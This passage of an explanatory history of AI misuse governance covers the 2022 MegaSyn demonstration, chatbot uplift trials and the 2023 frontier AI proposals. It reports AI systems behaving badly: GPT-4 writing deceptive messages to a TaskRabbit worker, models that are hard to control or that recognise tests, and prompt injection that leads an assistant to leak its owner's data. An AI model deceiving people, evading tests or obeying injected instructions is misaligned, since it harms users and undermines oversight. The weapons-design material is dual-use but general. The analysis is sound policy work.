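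Companies withhold some models even from vetted customers. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had much more powerful models than those they sold, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Misuse is only part of the reason, since the companies had also found these models hard to contain and control in internal tests. OpenAI's own staff now face restrictions that the company once applied to customers, and may use a new model only after a review.

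None of this helps with open-weight models, whose developers have to act before they publish. For safety, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it published in the autumn of 2026. According to The Next Web, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above its predecessor's 33 per cent. A model that is good at programming can probably infer much of what the missing texts contained. Anyone with the parameters can also train the model further on the material Moonshot left out, which is why Shevlane had thought limits on use needed protection against modification.

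### The four questions for 2019 to 2022

Shevlane and Dafoe focused mainly on misuse, as did the experiments with GPT-3. Crootof, the Partnership on AI and Weidinger's survey gave similar weight to misuse and to unintended harm, such as accidents and discrimination.

From 2020, most of this work was about fully general-purpose models. OpenAI reviewed each application of GPT-3 because the model had no particular purpose, and the misuse the company found was more varied than any list made in advance had covered.

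The harms people had in mind were mostly deception, fraud and extremism, though these could reach millions of readers. Weapons of mass destruction came up mainly in comparisons, such as Shevlane and Dafoe's uranium example and Shevlane's example of DNA companies. None of these studies tested whether a language model could help to build such a weapon.

The rules were voluntary, and nobody designed an international agreement. But the discussion had moved closer to compulsory rules than it had been with GPT-2. Crootof had considered legal liability, and Shevlane proposed that governments set standards for which abilities a provider may offer, and to whom. Such standards would bind the companies that supply models as well as the people who misuse the models.

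## The 2022 drug-discovery demonstration

Until March 2022, research on AI misuse had mentioned chemical weapons mainly as a comparison. That month, a commentary in Nature Machine Intelligence reported that a program for designing medicines had proposed thousands of candidate chemical weapons within hours. Two of its four authors, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that looks for treatments for rare and neglected diseases. The others were Filippa Lentzos, who works on science and international security at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

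### A question from Spiez

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states, has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), but the Biological Weapons Convention does not. Every two years, Spiez Laboratory and the university ETH Zurich hold a conference on research that could affect either treaty. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) explain in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* that the organisers choose speakers whose research could affect the treaties and bring them together with officials and people from industry.

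Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* dates the company's invitation to 2020. The conference took place online in September 2021 and was by invitation only, according to Spiez Laboratory's *International conferences in September 2021* (2021). The organisers wanted a talk on how AI drug-discovery tools could be misused.

The authors wrote of possible misuse that "the thought had never previously struck us." They had spent decades trying to keep harmful properties out of medicines, and they worked on computers rather than with dangerous substances. Even their projects on Ebola and neurotoxins had not made them think of weapons. Brackmann and colleagues report that the invitation to speak has prompted many speakers, as it did these authors, to start looking for possible misuse before they arrive. The Partnership on AI had asked researchers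 to do much the same whenever they published. In this case, an arms control body asked a company that no AI conference would have asked.

### What the program did

The company's program, MegaSyn, proposes molecules and uses models to predict what each would do in the body. It turns the predictions into a score and searches for molecules that score higher. Normally a molecule gains points if it seems likely to act on the target of a disease and loses points if it seems likely to be toxic. For the conference, the company set the program to reward predicted toxicity instead.

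In under six hours, MegaSyn generated about 40,000 molecules that scored above the team's chosen threshold. They included known nerve agents and new molecules that the models predicted to be at least as toxic.

The known agents are the best evidence that the search worked, because the team had not given the program their exact structures. But the team had steered the search towards substances of that kind, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. The new molecules are harder to judge because a predictive model is trained on substances that people have already tested, and it becomes less reliable the less a molecule resembles them. A program that searches for the highest scores will also tend to find molecules whose toxicity the model overestimates. Some of the 40,000 would therefore probably be less toxic than predicted, though nobody knows how many. A stricter threshold would also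 have produced a smaller total.

Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026), a review of computational drug design, points out that the exercise showed how easily someone can redirect such a program and how many molecules it then produces, but not that those molecules are toxic. The exercise also gave no evidence that anyone could make the molecules, keep them stable or deliver them to a victim.

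Urbina and Ekins could have gone a little further by having the computer narrow down the list. They told Scientific American that they stopped because the results made them uncomfortable and they wondered whether running the program at all had crossed an ethical line. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought they were right to stop, because once they had demonstrated a possible threat they had a duty not to take it further. But stopping left them unable to answer critics who asked whether the threat was real, because any experiment that settled the question would have been a step towards a weapon.

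### Publishing a warning

The authors published because they thought their colleagues were as unaware of the potential for misuse as they had been. Chemists who design drugs by computer are neither trained nor required to consider it. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes their fear that "it only takes one bad apple", such as a hostile state, to cause harm. Hendrix's *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* (2022) reports that they also wanted to protect their field, because they worried that public enthusiasm for AI in medicine could "flip" to concern about its risks.

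The commentary left out details of the method, which the journal's reviewers were able to see. Ekins described how much more had been cut in a later talk with the same title as the commentary, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. Spiez Laboratory reviewed and approved the text before submission, the authors censored it themselves, and then the editor and reviewers made further cuts. Publication took five months, and the journal accidentally released the commentary before telling the authors.

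This is close to the pre-publication risk assessment described in the 2018 report, with outside experts deciding how much to reveal. It is less clear how much the cuts protected anybody. The authors acknowledged that MegaSyn resembled software anyone could download. A competent chemist who had never thought of the central idea could learn it from the headline. The cuts would mainly have slowed less skilled people, who would also have found the later steps hardest.

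"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" made mostly mild proposals. It recommended that scientific conferences discuss misuse, that funding bodies ask applicants about the wider effects of their work, and that universities teach ethics to science students, especially in computing. It also recommended that companies adopt a code of conduct, train their staff and secure their software. It proposed a hotline for alerting the authorities to anyone designing toxic molecules for purposes other than medicine, and described companies that make chemicals to order as too loosely regulated.

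The commentary proposed two controls on access. Users might have to join a waiting list while the provider checked their credentials, and developers could offer models through an API, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. In this case a safeguard developed for a general-purpose model spread to narrow ones. The commentary cites the paper that introduced GPT-3, and Ekins later gave GPT-3's original waiting list as an example to follow.

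The commentary's other links to earlier research on AI misuse are weak. Its thirteen references omit the 2018 report but include a paper on requiring AI researchers to describe the wider effects of their work. Carina Prunkl, who co-wrote that paper, reviewed the commentary for the journal.

### Is design the difficult part?

The main objection was that attackers already have enough poisons to choose from. *No chemical killer AI (yet)*, by the chemist Marc-Michael Blum in the same journal, argued that known chemical weapons are easier to use than new ones, for which an attacker would have to work everything out from the beginning. Brackmann and colleagues repeated his point in September 2022 but still called the exercise a wake-up call. Invernizzi was one of them, so at least one author of the commentary accepted that it needed this context.

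The Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical that someone means to use as a weapon, so a new agent would be just as illegal as a known one. A new agent might be missing from the convention's lists of particular chemicals, but those lists serve mainly to guide inspectors.

von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, made the longest case against the commentary. He agreed that the exercise was possible and thought that anyone in computational drug design already knew it. He denied that it brought anybody closer to a weapon. A predicted effect is a small part of what a drug company needs to know, and many promising drugs fail because they do not work in patients or because nobody can make them at a reasonable cost. A weapon has to meet practical requirements of its own, which a prediction of toxicity does not address. Existing agents are deadly enough, and using a known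 one makes it easier to deny responsibility. He conceded that an agent which got around existing controls would interest an attacker, but said that the models of the time did not help anyone to find one.

His argument about need is strong for terrorists but somewhat weaker for states, because governments have sometimes wanted new agents. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union developed a new family of nerve agents although it already had others. People who study weapons programmes supported his argument about the obstacles. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes had repeatedly shown that "what seems possible theoretically may not be possible in practice". Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the work. That would matter most to states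 with good laboratories, which are also the attackers least likely to need the company's software.

von Csefalvay also opposed new rules. A determined government would get around an API or a lecture on ethics, while the many honest users of these methods would have to put up with the restrictions. He worried that alarming headlines would lead to regulation that made nobody safer. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley likewise thought regulation might be premature until somebody showed that the technology could readily help to produce weapons. Their objection applies better to compulsory restrictions than to most of what the authors had proposed. Training students and asking grant applicants about misuse cost little even if the danger is small.

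The authors replied that they had meant to start a discussion. Ekins told Scientific American that he did not want to portray the technology as bad, because it had a lot of value, and Lentzos hoped the work would be a springboard for policy. In July they published a one-page follow-up, *A teachable moment for dual-use* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022). In a podcast the following month, *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use* (Patja, Sewell and colleagues, 2022), Ekins and Lentzos discussed why governments needed to be more active in regulating machine learning software.

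In February 2023 the four authors published ten recommendations, which again included the waiting list and the API. They also recommended that a human stay involved in the process, and that industry and universities regulate their software and limit access to tools and expertise. But Ekins has come to share some of the critics' doubts. In his talk he asked whether the commentary should have appeared at all, and whether restrictions on AI might be part of a broader attack on science. He recommended that researchers weigh the risks and benefits before they start such a project, which his own team had not done.

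### How governments responded

The commentary reached officials within weeks. Ekins lists a meeting with the White House's science office and National Security Council in March 2022. In June he spoke to the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinates export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. He also heard from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the FBI, and in 2023 he travelled to Brazil for a programme sponsored by the US State Department. Few papers on AI misuse had attracted so much official interest so quickly. One reason is that governments already had specialists in chemical weapons threats, but nobody had a comparable responsibility for machine-written propaganda.

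The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to review scientific developments, so the OPCW had an official duty to take an interest. In June 2022 its scientific advisers and the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry held a workshop on AI in The Hague, with Ekins as the first invited speaker. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Chemistry* (Saeed, Hotchkiss and colleagues, 2023) reports a more cautious view from the last invited speaker, Connor Coley of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He said the dual-use concern was obvious but "should not be overblown", since predictions are only predictions and computers could not work out everything a chemist has to decide in a laboratory. Marwin Segler of Microsoft expected that complex work would still need chemists' expertise, although AI would make some of it more accessible. The workshop concluded that scientists needed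 more training on misuse and that tighter security around the software "may be appropriate".

More formal work followed in October 2024, when the OPCW and Morocco held a global conference on AI and the Convention in Rabat (OPCW, 2025). A temporary working group began its mandate in January 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The European Union and the United States helped to pay for the group, and China hosted its second meeting. In September 2026 China also hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety, where a vice minister offered to help develop AI tools useful for the prohibition of chemical weapons (People's Daily, *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods*, 2026).

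The demonstration gave officials an example they could describe in a sentence, but the commentary was only partly responsible for these developments. Chatbots became famous in the meantime, and the OPCW also wanted AI for its own inspectors. Still, governments were discussing the misuse of an existing AI system as a weapons problem before the proposals of 2023.

### Specialised design tools since 2022

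MegaSyn belongs to a class of tools that learn from chemical or biological data and produce or assess molecules. These tools pose a different problem from chatbots. The biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink argued, in an article summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that language models could let more people misuse biology, while biological design tools could help to create unusual agents that pose new threats. The design tools therefore matter most to people who already have skills, and chatbots to those who lack them. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* (2026) also distinguishes the two, though it predicts that researchers will use them together.

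The working group's report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that AI tools used to plan and assess chemicals were already changing chemistry, and that people could misuse them to reduce the expertise and time needed to design toxic chemicals. The same tools could help the OPCW anticipate new agents not on its lists. The group paid particular attention to automated laboratories, some of which customers can operate remotely. These laboratories are still mostly used in advanced research, but they reduce the need for practical skill and could remove some of the signs that inspectors use to recognise a weapons programme. When Coley and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley advised calm in 2022, they had relied on this need for practical skill.

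The OPCW's advisers recommended continued monitoring and a set of warning signs to share with member states. They did not report that anyone had made a chemical weapon with AI. Research on narrow models in chemistry has lagged behind, and *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (2026) observes that biology and very capable general AI have received most of the attention.

The emphasis on biology makes sense because a pathogen can spread from person to person, whereas a chemical harms only those it reaches. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025) argues that developers should test such models before release, starting with abilities that could contribute to a pandemic. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), by a committee of the US National Academies, is fairly reassuring. It found that existing tools could design simple things such as toxins, but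 that none could design a new virus, partly because suitable data was lacking. It also found that turning a design into something real still took laboratory work.

Part of that assessment was soon out of date. Later in 2025, scientists in California used AI to write new genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and some of the viruses worked. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) notes the concern that similar methods might be applied to small viruses that could cause a pandemic. That concern is still about future work, since viruses that infect bacteria are much simpler to work with and harmless to people.

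In 2025 Microsoft researchers tested the software that DNA companies use to screen orders and found that it missed many toxic proteins that AI tools had redesigned on a computer. They told the software's makers, who improved it before the study appeared. The new versions caught about 97 per cent of the designs that seemed most likely to work. Shevlane and Dafoe had doubted that practices from computer security would suit AI, but this case followed them closely because a few companies could install the fix.

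President Biden's 2023 executive order treated biological models as a special risk. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, it required developers to report on models trained mainly on biological data at a computing-power threshold a thousand times lower than the one for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Chatbots and novices

Von Csefalvay argued that designing a poison is the easy part. If so, a program that only designs poisons adds little danger, but a chatbot is more worrying because it could also help with the practical difficulties on which critics in 2022 based their argument. It can explain a paper, suggest why an experiment failed and answer follow-up questions.

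Several groups have tested how much chatbots help by comparing people who could use a language model with people who had only the internet. These trials covered biology, so they provide little direct evidence about chemical weapons.

| Trial | Participants | Kind of work | Effect of having a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students | Written answers | Slightly more accurate, but not statistically significant |
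| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups | Written plans | Scores about two and a half times as high |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | Novices | Biology problems on a computer | About four times as accurate |
| Active Site, 2026 | 153 novices | Eight weeks in a laboratory | No significant difference in completing the work |

By 2025, chatbots had become much more helpful with written tasks. A laboratory trial run by the research organisation Active Site suggests that this help does not carry over fully to practical laboratory work. Only 5.2 per cent of participants with a language model completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without one. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the group with a model did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The result is good evidence that a chatbot did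 not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers in 2025. It is poor evidence about what one could do now, because the trial tested models from the middle of 2025, which are far weaker than those of late 2026.

Developers added safeguards before they had proof of the danger. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including filters for dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model, because it could no longer rule out that the model would give substantial help with such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that several companies had added safeguards for this reason. OpenAI had also acted on uncertainty with GPT-2 in 2019, but the harm feared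 then was far smaller.

These safeguards address a different problem from the one Collaborations Pharmaceuticals raised, because a chatbot filter does not stop a chemist from running a specialised program privately.

### The demonstration and the four questions

The commentary was entirely about misuse, not malfunction or loss of control, because MegaSyn did what the researchers had asked.

The 2022 demonstration used MegaSyn, a narrow drug-discovery model. Proposals in 2023 cited the demonstration as evidence of danger, although their definitions of frontier AI excluded models like MegaSyn. That is a reason for caution about using it to support rules for chatbots, because MegaSyn could propose a molecule but could not explain what to do next.

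The 2022 drug-discovery demonstration did concern mass harm, though the harm was hypothetical. Unlike the researchers who had studied GPT-2 and GPT-3, its researchers were considering a weapon of mass destruction, and the AI system contributed something to the weapon's design.

The researchers asked for few binding rules on AI. Their first proposals relied mainly on training, codes of conduct and developers' own control of access, and they called more directly for regulation only in 2023. The Chemical Weapons Convention already prohibited anyone from making the weapons their program had designed, so they did not need to propose an international ban.

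## What the 2023 proposals said about misuse

The scientists who used a drug-design program to design poisons in 2022 spoke mainly to other scientists and to officials who already worked on weapons. A year later presidents and prime ministers were discussing the dangers of AI, largely because of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. By January more than 100 million people were using it, according to Murray (2023). In February a Microsoft chatbot told a journalist to leave his wife. In March OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model that did well on the American bar exam.

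*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) listed how politicians reacted. The White House invited the heads of AI companies to a meeting on 4 May, and a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rules for AI on 16 May. In June Britain announced a global summit on AI safety, and in July the UN Secretary-General addressed the Security Council on the subject.

Misuse was only part of what alarmed people. Neither Microsoft nor the journalist had wanted the company's chatbot to declare its love, so the declaration was an accident in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, though a harmless one.

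### Four international bodies

In July 2023, Ho and colleagues described four bodies that governments might create or develop from existing ones. Their definition of advanced AI covered both chatbots and a future superintelligence.

| Body | Task | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on about opportunities and risks | The UN's climate science panel |
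| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps check compliance | The UN's civil aviation agency, the IAEA |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and widen access to it | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together to make AI more reliable and harder to misuse | CERN, the European physics laboratory |

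Ho and colleagues put misuse first among the risks that countries share. AI could already help to reinvent dangerous chemicals and solve basic problems in biology, and they feared that malicious people anywhere could use such abilities to make weapons. They also warned of disinformation and of software that attacks critical infrastructure. They discussed accidents next, noting that engineers find it hard to make a system behave as intended in unfamiliar circumstances. As systems become more capable, people will increasingly want to rely on them where a failure would be serious.

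A country that regulates its own companies strictly can still suffer from AI misuse and accidents, because its citizens use foreign AI products and foreigners can use AI against them. This argument for international rules seems stronger for misuse than for accidents, because a criminal can look for the country with the weakest rules, while an accident will often hurt people close to whoever installed the system.

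The proposal's scientific examples fit it badly because they involve narrow models, while the proposed bodies would deal with general-purpose ones. The dangerous chemicals came from the 2022 drug-discovery study, and the biological problem was predicting the shapes of proteins, which DeepMind's program AlphaFold had largely solved.

The possibility of misuse also made two of the bodies harder to design. The Collaborative would have to share the benefits of powerful models without giving people something they could turn into a weapon, and it might need to exclude countries with warlike plans. Researchers at the Safety Project would need access to companies' best models, and some might copy what they saw. Ho and colleagues expected control to get harder over time because the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years. If many people could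 eventually build dangerous systems, governments might have to control the supply of chips. Ho and colleagues had reservations about all four bodies.

Ho and colleagues thanked participants in two seminars that discussed early versions of the work, in September 2022 and June 2023. The first was two months before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT did not give them the idea of international bodies for AI. The acknowledgement is much weaker evidence about misuse, because it does not include details of what people at the first seminar feared.

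### Rules for frontier models

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered what national governments could do, with the United States mainly in mind. They defined frontier AI models as very advanced foundation models that might be dangerous enough to pose "severe risks to public safety". They did not think any model on sale in 2023 was that dangerous. But nobody could predict when a dangerous ability would appear, so they wanted regulators to assume the next generation of models might have one.

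By severe risks they meant serious physical harm, or the disruption of essential parts of society worldwide, through either misuse or accident. They gave four examples of what a dangerous model might do:

- enable a non-expert to design and make a biological or chemical weapon
- produce and spread persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, with little human help
- attack computer systems with catastrophic results
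- escape human control by deceiving people

Weapons, disinformation and computer attacks are mainly dangers of misuse. Only the escape from human control belongs to accident risk.

Anderljung and colleagues thought that ordinary rules for software would fail for three reasons. They called one the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall performance improves smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, have sometimes appeared suddenly. Some researchers attribute this apparent suddenness to how people measure skills. Even so, users keep discovering abilities after a model's release. For instance, asking a language model to reason step by step makes it better at many problems.

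The deployment safety problem is that a developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once they have access to it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusal. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that get an AI assistant to send its owner's data to the attacker when it reads the message. Harmful requests may look just like harmless ones, since writing propaganda takes much the same skill as writing a company newsletter.

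Models also spread, which Anderljung and colleagues called the proliferation problem. Training one of the best models cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but using one cost very little, so far more people could misuse a model than build it. In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA only to researchers who applied for it. Within a week people had posted it on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting it to imitate ChatGPT, although later work found the imitation much weaker than the original. Thieves might also take a model before its developer releases it.

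Each problem makes the others worse. A company may publish a model without knowing that it can help someone make a weapon, and by the time anybody finds out, criminals may have copies that nobody can recall. Rules for particular sectors, such as policing or medicine, would not cover criminals and terrorists working outside those sectors. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted regulation to begin while a company was still developing its model.

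Anderljung and colleagues proposed a system with three "building blocks". First, experts, companies and the public would develop safety standards. Second, companies would tell regulators about the models they were building, and the law would protect employees who reported dangers. Third, governments would enforce the standards, by means that could range from voluntary certificates to fines and licences. A licence to release a model would resemble the approval that a new medicine needs. A licence to develop one has fewer precedents, though the United States requires laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens to register. Anderljung and colleagues considered licences excessive for the models of 2023.

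Under their draft standards, a company would test each model for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably people could control it, and would let outside experts do the same. The results would determine how it released the model:

| What the tests find | Example | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school-level biology questions | Releases it with no extra restrictions |
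| No severe risk, but much uncertainty | An assistant that summarises research as well as a person but has no new ideas | Watches its use closely, perhaps for a year |
| Severe risks, but also safe uses | An assistant that helps to create vaccines and could also predict which pathogens would evade them | Checks who the users are, forbids some uses and limits fine-tuning |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot sufficiently reduce | An assistant that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Withholds it, guards it against theft and considers deleting it |

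All of these examples come from biology, although disinformation and computer attacks were also on the list of dangers.

A capability would count as dangerous only if the model made the risk significantly higher than it would be without the model. This condition keeps regulators from classifying a chatbot as dangerous just for repeating information found in any library. Later trials applied the same principle by comparing novices who used a chatbot with novices who used only the internet.

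But tests of this kind require a finished or partly finished model, and a company has to know earlier whether the rules apply to it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested using computing power as a rough substitute, with a threshold of perhaps 10^26 operations for training. A regulator can check that number in advance, and only rich companies reach it. However, a fixed threshold would cover less as training methods improve. If efficiency doubled every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2023 would take an eighth of that in 2026, and would fall below the threshold despite having the same abilities. Anderljung and colleagues recognized this and suggested lowering the threshold over time.

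The paper also warned that licences could concentrate power in a few companies, and that an industry that supplies the expertise may write rules in its own favour. The second warning applies to the paper itself, since several of its 24 contributors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. Their involvement is a reason to examine the proposals carefully, but it does not show they are wrong.

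### Why the definition excludes narrow models

Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the ability to help non-experts make weapons was "starting to emerge", and they cited the drug-discovery study as their first evidence. But MegaSyn, the program in that study, is a narrow model, so it is not frontier AI by their definition.

The study is also weak evidence for their point, since experts ran the program and nobody made any of the molecules. Their other example, in which researchers connected a language model to the internet and a remotely operated laboratory, supports their point better. The researchers reported that the system sometimes complied with requests for illegal drugs and chemical weapons.

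Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left narrow models out of their definition of frontier AI. They thought someone who builds a program to find the most toxic compounds or the most virulent pathogens intends the harm or can at least foresee it, and is therefore easier to hold liable. They also thought existing laws should already cover such programs, and should be changed urgently where they did not. A foundation model that somebody could fine-tune to specialize in weapons would still count as frontier AI.

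This reasoning fits a terrorist who builds a poison-finding program from scratch, but not MegaSyn, which a company had built to find medicines. If a thief or a dishonest employee had reversed its scoring, the law could have punished that person but would not have required the company to test the program for misuse or guard it. Anderljung and colleagues wanted frontier model developers to have such duties.

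Trager and colleagues, by contrast, cited the same study in a footnote about abilities that surprise a model's creators, as a case of "unexpectedly dangerous capabilities". So of two closely related papers from the summer of 2023, one used MegaSyn as an example of foreseeable danger and the other as an example of unexpected danger. MegaSyn did nothing very surprising, since it only searched for what the researchers had set it to reward.

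A better reason to treat narrow models separately is that a regulator can describe what a toxicity predictor does and write a rule for programs of that kind, whereas nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do. But this justifies leaving narrow models out of a law only if a separate rule covers them. President Biden's short-lived reporting threshold for biological models was one such rule.

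### Tests for misuse and for loss of control

Rules that depend on how dangerous a model is are of little use unless somebody can measure the danger. In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers use two kinds of test. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could substantially help to cause serious harm. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model tends to use its abilities harmfully, for example by pursuing aims that neither its developer nor its user gave it.

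Shevlane and colleagues were concerned with disasters on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and with political upheavals such as a war between states. They cited a 2022 survey in which 36 per cent of AI researchers thought it plausible that AI would cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Respondents could have had any cause in mind, so the figure is weak evidence about misuse.

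"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposes that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it was misaligned. Developers do not have to decide which is more likely. Some of the abilities the paper lists would mostly help attackers, such as finding software flaws or obtaining weapons. Others matter more if the model itself is the adversary, such as recognising when researchers are testing it or copying itself to other computers.

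Shevlane and colleagues counted resistance to malicious users as part of alignment, alongside a willingness to let people shut the model down. But a model could allow shutdown without resisting malicious users. One that obeyed every user would be easy to control and very dangerous in the wrong hands, as the 2018 report had warned when it described systems to which anyone could add goals.

Developers had begun such tests before anyone required them. Before GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude were widely released, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the models could obtain resources and copy themselves. During these tests, GPT-4 generated deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. OpenAI and outside testers also examined how well GPT-4 could hack computers and buy certain chemicals.

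Tests have limits that regulators cannot remove. They miss dangers that nobody has thought of, and a model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. Testing can also help attackers, since news that a model can do something terrible might encourage a weapons programme, and another developer could train a model on the test questions. Researchers who debated publication norms after GPT-2 had faced the same difficulty. Shevlane and colleagues nevertheless wanted governments to require outside audits of highly capable general-purpose models. They set aside structural risks because examining a model reveals little about the society that will use it.

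### Certified countries and the Bletchley summit

Trager and colleagues adopted the definition of frontier AI from Anderljung's paper and asked how to apply rules for it worldwide. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would need to have adequate rules and enforce them to be certified. Members would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

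The plan borrows from civil aviation and from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. Treaty members often want others to take on the burden of punishing violators, so Trager and colleagues suggested making enforcement a condition of certification. A country that kept trading freely with an uncertified one would then risk losing its own certificate.

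The 2023 proposals argued that AI needed international rules partly because misuse crosses borders. An attacker could release an AI-designed chemical or biological agent far from where it was designed, and phishing and propaganda can reach people in any country. The proposals also cited accidents, reckless competition and human extinction as reasons for international rules. They acknowledged that nobody can reliably recognise misuse by technical means.

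The organisation that Trager and colleagues proposed would not deal with AI that states build for their armies or intelligence services. They thought that arms control would take longer, and that private companies led the field anyway. This leaves a large gap in the protection against misuse, because a government could build its own system to spy on dissidents or attack another country's power stations without breaking the rules. The 2018 report had treated states as likely culprits in both kinds of misuse.

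Governments agreed on far less when they met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised that substantial risks might come from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also mentioned disinformation and accepted that catastrophic harm, intended or not, was possible.

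Unlike Anderljung and colleagues, the governments counted some narrow models as frontier AI, provided they could cause harm and matched or exceeded the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. The second condition is hard to apply because it is unclear how to rank a narrow model such as MegaSyn against GPT-4, which could do thousands of things that MegaSyn could not.

The declaration was an agreement between rival powers that covered misuse, but it required little of them. The signatories promised to study the risks together, develop policies suited to their own circumstances and meet again in 2024. They said that companies developing frontier AI had a "particularly strong responsibility" to test it, but they created no licences, inspectors or penalties.

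### Superintelligence in the same year

Other widely read texts of 2023 hardly mention misuse. The earliest is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March that has gathered more than 31,000 signatures. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signatories worried about propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and losing control of civilisation. Only propaganda comes close to misuse, and the letter describes machines flooding the public with untruth without mentioning the people who might direct them. Some of the proposed remedies, such as ways to recognise synthetic media and trace leaked models, would still have hindered misuse.

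Two months later, three of OpenAI's founders proposed an AI counterpart to the IAEA in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought AI might surpass experts in most fields within ten years. The agency would inspect the most powerful projects and could restrict their release, but it would focus on existential threats. They wanted companies to remain free to develop less capable models without licences or audits, and judged the risks of existing systems to be about as serious as those of other internet technologies.

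In 2019 OpenAI withheld a far weaker model for fear of misuse. In 2023 its founders asked for exceptional measures only against superintelligence, which is nearly the opposite of the shift that supposedly happened that year. The high threshold also served OpenAI's commercial interests, since it was selling a popular chatbot. This does not show that the founders were insincere, because OpenAI had talked about AGI from the beginning.

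On 30 May many of the same people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories named in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement does not specify how AI would cause extinction, so people could sign it whether they feared an engineered plague or a machine beyond human control. According to the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks.

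The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed malicious use as one of AI's "immediate" risks and said governments also had to confront a future threat to human existence. He was asking people who already worried about misuse to consider extinction a concern as well.

This concern continued after 2023. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 134,000 people have signed it, over four times as many as signed the pause letter.

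### Present and future harms

Some researchers thought the warnings themselves did harm. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, Oxford professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) objected that talk of imagined long-term risks did a disservice to people AI was already hurting. They also pointed to AI's use of energy and water. *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks*, an article by European AI researchers in The Conversation, called superhuman AI even more speculative than general AI and asked readers to focus on systems that already made decisions in areas such as the labour market.

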